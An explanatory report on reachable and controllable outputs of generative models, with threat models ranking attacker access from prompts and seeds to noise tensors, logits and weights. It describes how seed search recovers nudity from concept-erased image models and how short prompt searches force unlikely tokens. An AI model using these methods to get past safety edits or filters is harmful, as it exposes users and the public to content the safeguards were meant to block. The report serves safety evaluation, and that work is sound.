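# Which outputs a generative model can be made to produce when an attacker controls the sampling process

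## How a model with fixed weights produces an output

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. It uses a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights. These are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The network only makes predictions, such as which word comes next or which part of a grainy image is noise. A separate procedure, the sampler, turns a series of these predictions into an output. The sampler has its own settings and usually draws random numbers, so someone who controls it can change the output without changing any weights.

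Several research groups have published methods for editing the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022, so that it stops drawing nudity. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested models edited in this way on 200 prompts from a nudity benchmark. They ran each prompt with one seed, the integer that starts the random number generator, and removed the prompts that produced nudity. They then ran the remaining prompts with 20 other seeds, without changing the weights or the wording of the prompts. For a model edited with ESD, a well-known method, 7% of the new pictures contained nudity.

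### Text, one token at a time

Sampling is easiest to follow in a language model, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the text so far, the network assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sampler draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This process, called autoregressive decoding, continues until the sampler draws an end token or reaches a length limit.

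A few settings change the token probabilities before the sampler draws a token. Temperature divides all the logits by a number T. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the sampler picks the most probable token more often. At T = 2 they become more even, at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example (at T = 1), both k = 2 and p = 0.9 remove the third token, and the sampler rescales the other two probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and uses no random numbers.

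Apart from the effects of rounding, softmax gives every token a probability above zero at every step, so every string of tokens up to the length limit is possible, however strange or harmful. Top-k and top-p sampling then exclude most of those strings. The support, meaning the outputs a sampler gives a probability above zero when nobody interferes, therefore depends on settings that are not learned in training.

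### Images, from noise to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a picture x(0), mix it with random Gaussian noise ε, and ask the network to predict the noise from the mixture:

x(t) = √a(t) · x(0) + √(1 − a(t)) · ε

Here t measures how far the corruption has gone, and a(t) falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error of the prediction. Sampling reverses the corruption, starting with a tensor (an array) of random numbers called the initial noise and removing a little noise at a time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a gradual refinement of coarse structures into fine details.

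Stable Diffusion 1.4 does all this in a compressed space, a design known as latent diffusion. The model works on a latent, an array of 4 by 64 by 64, or 16,384 numbers. This is 48 times smaller than a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which holds 786,432 numbers. After the last denoising step, a second network, the image decoder, expands the latent into a picture. The decoder also has fixed weights and adds no randomness. A third network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into vectors that the denoising network takes as input at every step.

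A single denoising step has two parts. The sampler first uses the predicted noise, ε̂, to estimate the clean image:

x̂ = (x(t) − √(1 − a(t)) · ε̂) / √a(t)

It then puts some noise back, enough for an earlier and less corrupted time t′:

x(t′) = √a(t′) · x̂ + √(1 − a(t′) − σ²) · ε̂ + σ · z

where z is fresh random noise and σ its strength. *Local Patches Meet Global Context* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, spells out how a single parameter, eta (η), fixes that strength:

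σ = η · √((1 − a(t′)) / (1 − a(t))) · √(1 − a(t) / a(t′))

Suppose a step takes a from 0.5 to 0.8. The new state must then carry noise with a variance of 0.2, whatever eta is. When eta is 1, fresh noise supplies 0.15 of that variance and the network's noise estimate supplies 0.05. This is the original sampler, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models). When eta is 0, the estimate supplies all of it. This is DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which is deterministic. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) states that the initial latent uniquely determines the image under DDIM, given the same prompt and settings. The 16,384 numbers in that latent therefore determine everything the prompt leaves open. DDPM with 50 steps draws about 800,000 more random numbers during sampling.

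The seed always sets the initial noise, and in a stochastic sampler it also sets the noise at the intermediate steps. Its effect on the image can be surprisingly regular. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that some seeds consistently produced greyscale images or large areas of sky, and that a classifier predicted an image's seed with over 99.9% accuracy.

The same weights work with all of these samplers. According to *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023), the training objective is equivalent for any value of σ, so a network trained for DDPM can run under DDIM without further training. The number of steps can also vary. *MAGiDiff* (2026), a paper on images of the Sun, gives typical figures of about 1,000 steps for DDPM and about 50 for DDIM. The schedule is the number, size and order of the steps, together with the amount of noise at each. Some models, such as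 SD-Turbo, can go from noise to picture in one step. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) found that in these models too, a supposedly erased concept could appear or not depending on the initial noise.

Newer image models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use flow matching. The network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which each number in the latent should change to move from noise towards data. The basic sampler takes K equal steps, each time adding 1/K of the predicted velocity to the current latent. It draws no new noise, so the initial noise again determines the result.

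Some language models also refine a whole output at once. A masked diffusion language model starts with a fixed number of blank positions. At each step the network computes logits for all the blanks together, and the sampler picks some positions, draws tokens for them and leaves the rest blank for later steps. Temperature and the cut-offs work as before. The order in which the sampler fills the blanks can also change the output, because each filled position influences the predictions for the others.

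### Guidance

A diffusion model that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replaced the label that described an image with an empty one at random, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. At each sampling step the network then runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

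guided prediction = unconditional + w · (conditional − unconditional)

The difference in brackets is the part of the prediction that comes from the prompt, and w, the guidance strength, scales it. With w = 0 the prompt has no effect. With w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction. Above 1 the sampler goes further, and as *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains, it also moves away from what the model would have drawn without a prompt. A common value for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. If the unconditional prediction for some number in the latent is 0.2 and the conditional one 0.3, the sampler then uses 0.95, a value that the network predicted in neither case. (Ho and Salimans count from a different zero, so their w is smaller by 1.)

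Guidance improves quality but reduces variety. Ho and Salimans compare it to low-temperature sampling, and note that the more obvious equivalents of a low temperature, such as reducing the noise in the sampling steps, give blurry images in diffusion models. The formula doesn't restrict w to sensible values or require the second prompt to be empty.

### One equation for all of them

These procedures look different, but all of them are loops around a fixed network. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write the loop in the notation of control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft and power grids:

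s(k+1) = φ(s(k), F(s(k)), u(k))

The state s(k) is the unfinished output after k steps, plus anything else the network needs to read, such as the prompt and the step number. F is the network with its weights fixed. The sampler φ computes the next state from the current state and the network's prediction. The control input u(k) is anything in the process that somebody may set. The loop ends after K steps, and a fixed decoder turns s(K) into text or an image.

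| | Autoregressive text | Masked diffusion text | Diffusion images | Flow-matching images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s(0) | prompt | prompt and blank positions | initial noise and prompt | initial noise and prompt |
| F | logits for the next token | logits for every blank | predicted noise, with and without the prompt | predicted velocity, with and without the prompt |
| φ | draw a token and append it | draw tokens and fill some blanks | estimate the clean image, put some noise back | move a short way along the velocity |
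| u(k) | temperature, top-k, top-p, the random draw | the same, and which blanks to fill | w, eta, fresh noise, size of the step | w, size of the step |

The prompt and the initial noise enter only once, as parts of s(0). If an attacker can choose them, they also count as control inputs, applied before the first step. A random number generator normally supplies the random draws, but these also count as control inputs if an attacker can replace the generator's numbers.

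Amo Alonso and Pavone have the builders of AI systems in mind. They treat u(k) as a correction that keeps generation on course, and compute it at each step from the current state. The same equation applies when an attacker supplies the input. An attacker who can read the intermediate states can choose each input in response to them, while one who sees only the finished output has to fix the inputs in advance. In either case, the model's reachable set is the set of outputs that the available inputs can produce.

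### Where safety sits

For language models, the main way developers make F itself safer is refusal training. They continue training the model on examples of declined requests, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer. This changes the logits so that the tokens of a refusal become very probable after a harmful request, but the softmax still gives every other token a nonzero probability.

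Another way is to filter the training data to remove the unwanted material. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same flow-matching image model on collections of about 8 million images with different shares of unsafe ones. They tested it on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to provoke unsafe pictures. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 20.6% of the outputs were too. With no unsafe training images, the rate was 16.6%, and a much stricter filter, which removed any image flagged by at least one of four classifiers, lowered it only to 13.6%. They think this is probably because the network can compose an unsafe picture from elements it learned in safe ones. With ordinary prompts, the rate stayed near 1% whatever the training data.

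The opening case involves concept erasure, which edits a finished model's weights so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or an artist's style. This is far cheaper than training a new model on cleaner data. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) divides the methods into those that train the model against its own guidance signal, those that weaken the links between the words of a prompt and regions of the image, and those that calculate the new weights with a formula. ESD belongs to the first group, and in effect it copies a sampler setting into the weights. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) gives its training target as the guidance formula with a negative w, so the edited network learns to answer the forbidden prompt with the prediction that the original network would have given if guidance had pushed away from the concept.

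Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two effects an edit of this kind can have. In avoidance, the edited model steers away from the concept when a prompt names it but may still be able to draw it. In destruction, the edit makes the concept itself unlikely. They place ESD nearer to avoidance. Destroying a concept can also impair unrelated ones. After the bluntest method they tested, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, a classifier recognised unrelated objects and styles in only 52% of the images meant to show them, against 75% after a gentler edit.

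Other protections sit outside the weights. A prompt filter inspects or rewrites the request before it reaches the network. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes one that replaces problematic words or adds a safe ending to the prompt, without changing the image model's parameters. An output filter, such as the safety checker that ships with Stable Diffusion, checks the finished result. The serving code, which runs the model for its users, lets them change some of the settings in u(k) and fixes the rest. These protections work only while the developer runs the model. Friedrich and colleagues point out that when a developer publishes the weights, users can remove the defences that act during generation. Users can then also write their own serving code.

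## What reachable and controllable mean for a generative model

The admissible set, U, contains every control input available to an attacker at a given level of access. For a visitor to a website that runs the model, U might contain only the prompts up to some length. Someone who writes the serving code can set anything in the sampler, so their U also contains every noise tensor, guidance strength and choice of token. These two attackers can therefore get different outputs from the same weights.

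The reachable set is everything that an attacker can get out of the model in this way. For fixed weights, a starting state s(0) and a number of steps K, it is

R(s(0), U, K) = { y : some u(0), …, u(K−1) in U lead from s(0) to the output y }

An output is reachable if at least one sequence of inputs produces it, even if every other sequence fails. Adding inputs to U can therefore add outputs to the reachable set but can't remove any, because the old sequences are still available.

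Here s(0) contains only what the attacker cannot choose, such as the developer's hidden instructions, the earlier part of a conversation or another user's prompt. A step is usually one pass through the sampling loop, but in a conversation it can be a whole turn, made up of the attacker's message and the model's reply.

### Where the definitions come from

Engineers first worked out these ideas for machines, and Rudolf Kalman set out a general theory of control systems in 1960. For example, the state of a cart on a rail consists of its position and speed. At each step the position grows by the current speed, and the engine adds an input u to the speed. If the cart stands still at position 0, the inputs 5 and −5 bring it to rest at position 5 in two steps. With an engine of unlimited strength, two steps are enough to go from any position and speed to any other. If the admissible set contains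 only inputs between −1 and 1, the same cart needs five steps to go from rest at position 0 to rest at position 5.

For a linear system like this one with unlimited inputs, a short matrix calculation shows whether every state is reachable. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a large neural network, which is nonlinear and has a state of many thousands of numbers, so researchers argue from assumptions or run experiments. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), traces the contact between control theory and AI back to the cybernetics of the 1940s and reports that work on control theory and language models accelerated from 2023.

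Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, were to their knowledge the first to define controllability formally for a language model. Users had recently coaxed a popular chatbot into disturbing statements, and the researchers wanted to know whether an adversary could steer such a system into any state. They concluded that an adversary with enough time and memory could steer it into any state that is a meaningful sentence. The argument rests on a postulate that a well-trained model is surjective on meaningful sentences, meaning that at least one input leads to each of them. They call this postulate the most fragile element of their analysis, and testing it would have required infeasibly large experiments.

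Later that year, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied the question experimentally in *What's the Magic Word?*. For each of a set of short Wikipedia passages, they used search algorithms to look for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most probable next one. They allowed nonsense prompts, which Soatto and colleagues had left out. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, then extended the definitions to image models and to any type of control input. They also published software that estimates reachable sets by sampling, with bounds on how many samples it needs.

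### From every starting state, or from most

A model is controllable on a set of outputs if every output in the set is reachable from every starting state. The attacker may use different inputs for different starting states, so controllability doesn't require a single prompt that works from all of them. The condition is still demanding, because, as Amo Alonso and Pavone note, one starting state can be enough to leave no output reachable from all of them.

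Partial controllability requires an output to be reachable from most starting states rather than all of them. Cheng and colleagues define the α-controllable set as the outputs that are reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of the starting states. In their example, a conversation can begin in four ways, and the user then asks for a sentence of a certain length. Suppose that each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 is reachable from exactly three of the four beginnings. With α at 0.25, all four lengths are in the α-controllable set. But if each length is unreachable from a different beginning, all four lengths are not reachable from any single beginning. Whether an output is reachable from "most" starting states also depends on which ones the tester samples, and how often.

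In one of their experiments, three small language models received requests for text of a given formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, with α at 0.1. After five turns of plain requests and corrections, none of the models covered the whole scale. When the first request also included five examples, two of them did. The weights were the same in both runs.

A model is not controllable over a set of outputs if at least one of them is unreachable from at least one starting state. This is not evidence of safety, because an attacker who can open a new conversation can try another starting state. To rule out a harmful output, a developer has to show that it is unreachable from every starting state an attacker could encounter, which is a much stronger claim.

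### Three tokens at three positions

For example, a toy model might write strings of exactly three tokens, giving A a probability of 0.90, B 0.09 and C 0.01 at each position, whatever came before. If the sampler draws from these probabilities without restriction, the sampler's support consists of all 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strings. The most likely is AAA, at 72.9%, and the least likely is CCC, at one in a million.

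Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps A and B, because A's probability is below 0.95 and their combined probability is 0.99. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible three-token strings. Greedy decoding always produces AAA.

Now suppose an attacker can replace the random draws. The sampler turns a random number between 0 and 1 into a token, for instance A below 0.90, B from 0.90 to 0.99, and C above 0.99. An attacker who supplies 0.995 three times gets CCC with certainty. This fails under top-p sampling, because the sampler has already removed C and no random number can produce it. An attacker who can pick each token directly can get any string from any of the three samplers.

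| Number of possible strings | No cut-off | Top-p at 0.95 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes (the support) | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Attacker sets the random draws | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Attacker picks every token | 27 | 27 | 27 |

The bottom row is somewhat trivial, because an attacker who picks every token could have typed the string without a model. Bhargava and colleagues exclude this case for that reason, counting an output as reachable only if the model generates it after the control input ends. An attacker who picks only some tokens and leaves the rest to the model is a more serious concern. The definition of the reachable set covers both cases.

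### Support, likelihood and the search for an input

The reachable set can differ from the support. The greedy column shows how far beyond the support an attacker can go, but an attacker may also reach only part of it. An attacker who can only choose among four seeds gets at most four of the 27 strings in the unrestricted sampler's support.

The terminology in the literature can be confusing. Soatto and colleagues define the reachable set of a first token as everything that random sampling could generate from it, which is the support of the output distribution. They then narrow this set to the sentences that the model generates with probability at least θ, and reserve the word "controllable" for the case where θ is close to 1. Such a threshold is useful whenever the sampler draws random numbers that the attacker cannot set, because the same inputs can then give different outputs. A definition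 of "reachable" must then specify how probable an output has to be under the attacker's best input.

How likely an output is depends on the control input. In the toy model, CCC normally has a probability of one in a million, but an attacker who sets the random draws can produce it every time. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 does not let an attacker force CCC, but it increases the probability to about one in 2,450.

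In experiments by Bhargava and colleagues, prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the tokens that a language model had ranked as least likely its most likely choice. They also drew target tokens evenly from the whole ranking and tested them on Falcon-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Prompts of up to ten tokens made 46% of these targets the model's most likely choice, and among those, low-ranked tokens did not need noticeably longer prompts than high-ranked ones. When they tried only the 75 most likely tokens for each of 25 passages, the search for a prompt succeeded at least 85% of the time in every model, so a high rank made success more likely but did not guarantee it.

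Training adjusts likelihoods, so a developer can make a harmful continuation very improbable after ordinary prompts without learning much about the prompts an attacker would choose. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that likelihood-based measures such as cross-entropy, the usual training loss, cannot guarantee that an output is outside the reachable set. Their tests covered single tokens under greedy decoding, so they don't show that long harmful texts, which require many correct tokens in sequence, are as easy to reach.

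The 54% of targets that the search didn't reach may be unreachable, or the search may have missed a prompt that works. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens, and no search can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Because a failed search doesn't prove that an output is unreachable, experiments of this type give a lower bound on the reachable set, as Bhargava and colleagues say of theirs.

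### Limits on the attacker's budget

An input that exists but that nobody can find is no use to an attacker. For practical purposes one needs a smaller set, which takes the cost of the search into account. Let b be the attacker's budget, in queries to the model or in computation, and q a probability of success, such as one half. The budgeted reachable set is then

R(b) = { y : the search finds, at a cost of at most b and with probability at least q, inputs in U that produce y }

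R(b) lies inside the ordinary reachable set and grows with the budget. Suppose an attacker wants CCC and can only query the unrestricted toy sampler repeatedly. A thousand queries give a 0.1% chance of producing it at least once, and about 693,000 queries give a 50% chance. If the attacker can also set the temperature to 2, a thousand queries give a chance of about 33%. A developer who limits each account to a thousand queries might reasonably accept a 0.1% chance but not a 33% chance.

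This definition requires fixing the search method before choosing the target. Otherwise every reachable output would be reachable on a tiny budget, since for each of them there is a "search" that has the right input written into it. A budgeted reachable set therefore belongs to a particular attack or family of attacks. Someone who invents a better attack enlarges R(b) without changing the weights, while the ordinary reachable set stays the same. A test that found nothing within its budget in 2024 is weak evidence of what the attacks of 2026 would find within the same budget.

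A limit on the size of the input is simpler, because it removes inputs from U without changing the rest of the definition. Suppose the toy model uses greedy decoding and the attacker may replace the chosen token at a limited number of positions. With no replacements, the model can produce only AAA. The attacker can make it produce 7 strings with at most one replacement, 19 with at most two, and all 27 with at most three.

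A prompt's size is naturally measured by its length. Bhargava and colleagues call a model k-ε controllable on a collection of passages and target outputs if prompts of at most k tokens reach all but a fraction ε of the targets. In their tests on Wikipedia passages, prompts of ten tokens or fewer reached the actual next token in over 97% of 5,000 cases, so ε was below 0.03. They also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. If the fixed text shifts the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The largest shift that a prompt may be able to correct grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs excluded. The proof does not extend to a whole model, which stacks many such layers with other operations between them.

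In a conversation, the budget can also be a number of turns. Soatto and colleagues describe an adversary who tries to minimise the expected number of turns before a chatbot produces something toxic, and a designer who tries to maximise it while changing ordinary conversations as little as possible. They consider this problem intractable for current chatbots without further assumptions, but the formulation is useful because it measures safety by the effort an attack requires.

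### Sorting outputs into classes

A tiny change in a single number of the latent gives a different output that looks the same, so researchers usually care whether an output has some property rather than what its exact values are. They therefore use a readout, a function that assigns each output to a class or gives it a measurement. A readout might classify pictures by whether they contain nudity, count the cars in a picture or measure the length of a sentence. A class is reachable if at least one output in it is reachable. Soatto and colleagues similarly defined a meaning as a class of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent.

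Measurements on a continuous scale need some tolerance. There are only countably many prompts, so a formality score of exactly one third may not be reachable even if scores very close to it are. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept any score within a chosen margin of the target, for example 0.05 on either side.

The choice of readout can change the answer completely. Suppose C in the toy model stands for something harmful. The table compares three readouts for the same weights, first under unrestricted sampling, then under greedy decoding with an attacker who can replace tokens.

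| Harmful if the string … | Strings in the class | Chance under unrestricted sampling | Replacements needed under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains a C | 19 | 3% | 1 |
| contains at least two Cs | 7 | 0.03% | 2 |
| is CCC | 1 | 0.0001% | 3 |

If the attacker can make only one replacement, the harmful class is reachable under the top definition and unreachable under the other two. Because a narrow readout can give a more reassuring result than a broad one, a developer or a critic can choose the readout that produces the result they want.

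Real models are similarly more controllable for some properties than for others, so calling a model controllable means little without naming the property. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemma3-4B, a language model from Google, almost perfectly followed requests for a string of a given length or for an even or odd number, but poorly followed requests for a given level of formality. The image models they tested had trouble producing the requested number of objects and more trouble putting an object in the requested place.

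For safety tests, Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into just two classes, safe and unsafe, because the number of samples needed grows with the number of classes. But this puts a mildly suggestive picture in the same class as the worst picture the model can produce. If any unsafe output is reachable, the two-class test can't distinguish a model that can reach only the mild cases from one that can reach every unsafe output.

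In practice the readout is often another neural network, and its errors affect the result. If a nudity detector misses nudity in drawings, a model that can produce nudity only as drawings will appear unable to produce it. False positives are a particular problem when an attacker tunes the initial noise against the detector, because the search may end in a meaningless pattern that the detector flags. The test then counts nudity as reached although no person would see any. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not transfer to a different readout.

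The difficulty remains when people judge the outputs. Soatto and colleagues point out that if only half of a sentence's readers call it toxic, the class of toxic sentences is poorly defined. For such borderline outputs, whether a model can reach the harmful class depends on who is judging.

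## What the attacker controls: threat models ordered by access

A threat model states what an attacker can do, knows and wants. For a generative model, what the attacker can do is the admissible set. Adding inputs to this set never removes an output from the reachable set. In symbols, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

if U₁ ⊆ U₂, then R(s(0), U₁, K) ⊆ R(s(0), U₂, K)

Because of this inclusion rule, an attack that works with prompts alone also works for someone who controls both the prompt and the noise, and a proof that an output is unreachable with control of both also covers everyone who controls only the prompt. The reverse inferences fail, which is a problem for safety testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that companies often let outside evaluators query a model and read its outputs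 but not look inside it. Finding nothing harmful with this access is weak evidence about what someone could produce by downloading the weights and writing a new sampler. Evaluators also have less time than attackers. Two organisations, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, before its release.

The rule applies only to attackers working with the same weights. Some evaluators receive a "helpful-only" version of a model, which doesn't refuse requests. Its weights may differ from those of the released model, and if they do, the rule can't be used to compare the two models' reachable sets.

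Controlling more inputs may also give an attacker no new outputs. In the three-token toy model, an attacker who controlled the random draws could still produce only 27 strings, but could guarantee one that otherwise had a one-in-a-million chance.

### Twelve kinds of access

The rule gives only a partial order, so it leaves some pairs of attackers unranked. Suppose one attacker can type any prompt into an image site that always starts from the same noise, and another can replace the noise but can't change the user's prompt. Neither admissible set contains the other, so we can't use the rule to determine which attacker can produce more outputs. If every picture could be produced from some noise regardless of the prompt, the attacker who controls the noise could produce any picture.

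The table lists the main inputs an attacker can control, roughly from most to least widely available. The sizes are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and, for text, Falcon-7B. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send requests to a hosted model.

| Control input | Who typically has it | Size of the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | any visitor to a chatbot or image site | about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens |
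| Repeated sampling | the same visitor, up to a usage limit | one random output per try |
| Exposed decoding settings | customers of some text APIs | a few numbers, such as temperature and top-p |
| First words of the reply | customers of some text APIs | the same as a prompt of equal length |
| Integer seed | users of many image tools, customers of some text APIs | at most 2^32 outputs per prompt with a 32-bit seed |
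| Full initial noise | anyone who runs the model | 16,384 numbers |
| Noise at every step | anyone who runs the model | about 819,000 numbers under DDPM |
| Guidance strength | users of many image tools (one value), anyone who runs the model (one per step) | 1 to 50 numbers |
| Schedule | users of many image tools (number of steps), anyone who runs the model (all of it) | about 10^85 ways to pick 50 of 1,000 noise levels |
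| Intermediate states | anyone who runs the model | 16,384 numbers at each step |
| Logits or activations | anyone who runs the model, a few outside evaluators (often only to read them) | about 65,000 logits per token, and many more activations |
| Weights | anyone who downloads an open model, some of the developer's staff | every number in the network |

Activations are the numbers that pass between the layers of a network while it computes a prediction.

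Some of these rows do contain others. Each seed determines a particular set of noise tensors, so an attacker who can set the noise at every step can reproduce the output of any seed. An attacker who can overwrite the intermediate states can write in the states that any choice of noise or guidance strength would have produced. In a language model, temperature and the cut-offs are operations on the logits, so control of the logits includes control of both. It also includes control of the first words of the reply, since the attacker can make any token certain.

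At the far end of these chains, the attacker can supply the output directly. Someone who can overwrite the last latent can paste in a finished picture, and someone who picks every token can type the text. The bottom row is also at the limit of this report's scope, because retraining an open model changes the weights, which stay fixed in the other rows.

Security work often sorts attackers by their role instead. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) distinguishes a member of the public with API access, a collaborator who also knows part of the design, an insider with the whole code base, and a supply-chain attacker who tampers with software that the victim installs. Each of the first three has more access than the one before. The supply-chain attacker doesn't fit into this order, because they have access to the libraries but not necessarily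 to the victim's prompts or training data.

### What commercial interfaces expose

The largest providers of language models have been withdrawing sampler settings from their customers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic told developers to set either temperature or top-p but not both. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, the August 20, 2026 version of Anthropic's Python library removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the methods for sending messages.

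Anthropic also prevents customers from writing the first words of the reply. According to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a request that supplies them returns an error, as it did with Claude Fable 5. The newer model also rejects requests that force it to call a tool (an outside program), which Claude Fable 5 accepted. Customers can still choose the model and how much effort it spends on reasoning. Their programs also send the earlier turns of the conversation, including the replies attributed to the model.

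OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, seems to be similarly closed. The model does not accept a temperature setting while its reasoning is on, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many providers' models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and none turns reasoning off. Together these imply that customers cannot set the temperature at all.

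Google's documentation is less consistent. A code comment in Google's Japanese guide to configuring its models, *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, lists temperature, top-k, top-p and three other settings as no longer supported by the latest general-use Gemini models. Yet an example in Google's *Content generation parameters* sets temperature, top-k and top-p for Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with a seed. Google's API reference still has fields for those three settings and one for requesting log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities), though a listed field doesn't guarantee that every model supports it. The seed isn't on the list of unsupported settings, so customers may still be able to choose it.

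These changes shrink the admissible set for people who use hosted models, for many customers to little more than the conversation and repeated sampling. They don't affect models that people run themselves. For example, the open-source library that many people use for Stable Diffusion accepts the entire initial noise tensor as an ordinary argument.

### Counting inputs and dimensions

The size of a channel limits how many different outputs an attacker can select. A 32-bit seed has 2^32 values, or about 4.3 billion, so an attacker who controls only the seed can select at most that many pictures if the prompt and all other settings are fixed. There are up to 2^1,048,576 initial noise tensors at 64-bit precision, and the seed can produce only a tiny fraction of them.

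The share matters less if the attacker wants any picture of a certain kind. Suppose one picture in a million from some prompt falls into a harmful class. About 4,300 of the seeds should then produce one, and a random search should need about a million tries. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 3 to 5 seconds per picture on a single graphics card. At that speed, a million tries would take five to eight weeks, and trying every seed would take 400 to 700 years.

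Guidance strength is a continuous setting, so counting its values doesn't help, but counting dimensions does. Suppose an attacker can set a separate strength at each of 50 steps, with everything else fixed. The sampler then computes a function from 50 numbers to a latent of 16,384 numbers. Limit each strength to some range and cut every range into N equal parts, which makes N^50 small boxes of settings. The network's functions are smooth, so settings that lie close together lead to latents that lie close together. Each box therefore ends up inside a cube whose sides are at most c/N long, for some constant c. The total volume of these cubes is at most

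N^50 · (c/N)^16,384 = c^16,384 / N^16,334

This falls to zero as N grows. The reachable latents form a set of at most 50 dimensions, so in a space of 16,384 dimensions they have measure zero, or no volume, just as a line in a plane has no area.

Adding the other settings of an ordinary image tool doesn't change the result, because there are only countably many combinations of prompts, seeds and step counts, and a countable union of sets of measure zero has measure zero. An attacker who sets the initial noise can choose 16,384 numbers freely. The powers of N then cancel and the bound no longer shrinks, so this argument can't exclude any latents. That doesn't prove that every latent can be reached by choosing the noise.

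A set of outputs can have measure zero and still contain harmful images. Stable Diffusion's decoder turns 16,384 numbers into the 786,432 numbers of a picture, so by the same argument all the pictures the model can produce, including all the nudity that concept erasure is meant to remove, have measure zero among all possible pictures.

A class of harmful images usually has volume in the latent space, because small changes to a latent leave the picture looking the same. A 50-dimensional set can therefore pass through a harmful region, just as a line, which has no area, can cross a blot of ink on paper. Guidance also pushes towards whatever the prompt describes, rather than moving through the space at random.

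The argument does rule out an exact copy of a target that someone else has picked. If a person draws a latent at random from the whole space, the probability that some guidance setting reproduces it exactly is zero. Allowing for errors too small to see helps the attacker only a little. With 1,000 distinguishable values for each strength, there are 10^150 combinations of strengths, whereas there are 10^16,384 possible latents even with just ten distinguishable levels per number. Guidance alone is therefore a poor tool for reproducing an arbitrary photograph, but it may be enough to produce some picture of a forbidden kind.

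### Knowledge, feedback and the victim

Two attackers with the same admissible set have the same reachable set, even if one has a copy of the weights and the other sees only finished pictures. What they know affects the budgeted reachable set instead. Suppose both want to adjust the initial noise until a classifier's score rises. The attacker with the weights can calculate a gradient, which gives the effect of each of the noise's 16,384 numbers on the score, using about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. The other could estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time and rerunning the model, but at 3 to 5 seconds per picture, a single gradient would take 14 to 23 hours. Some search methods need fewer runs but work from rougher estimates.

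The usual labels, black-box, grey-box and white-box access, mostly describe this knowledge, and papers define them differently. For Charnock and colleagues, grey-box access means limited access to a model's internals, such as activations or log-probabilities. *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of threats to diffusion models (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), uses the term for an attacker who extracts the network's output at every denoising step but doesn't have the weights. Both reserve "white-box" for full access, which the survey describes as common among users of open-source models. None of these labels specifies whether the attacker can choose the seed or the guidance strength, and someone with only black-box knowledge may well control both.

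Attackers also differ in whether they can react to what happens during sampling. Amo Alonso and Pavone separate controllers that read and change a model's internal state from those that act only through the conversation and see only the replies. With a deterministic sampler, reacting makes effective inputs easier to find but doesn't enlarge the reachable set, because the attacker could have chosen the same inputs in advance.

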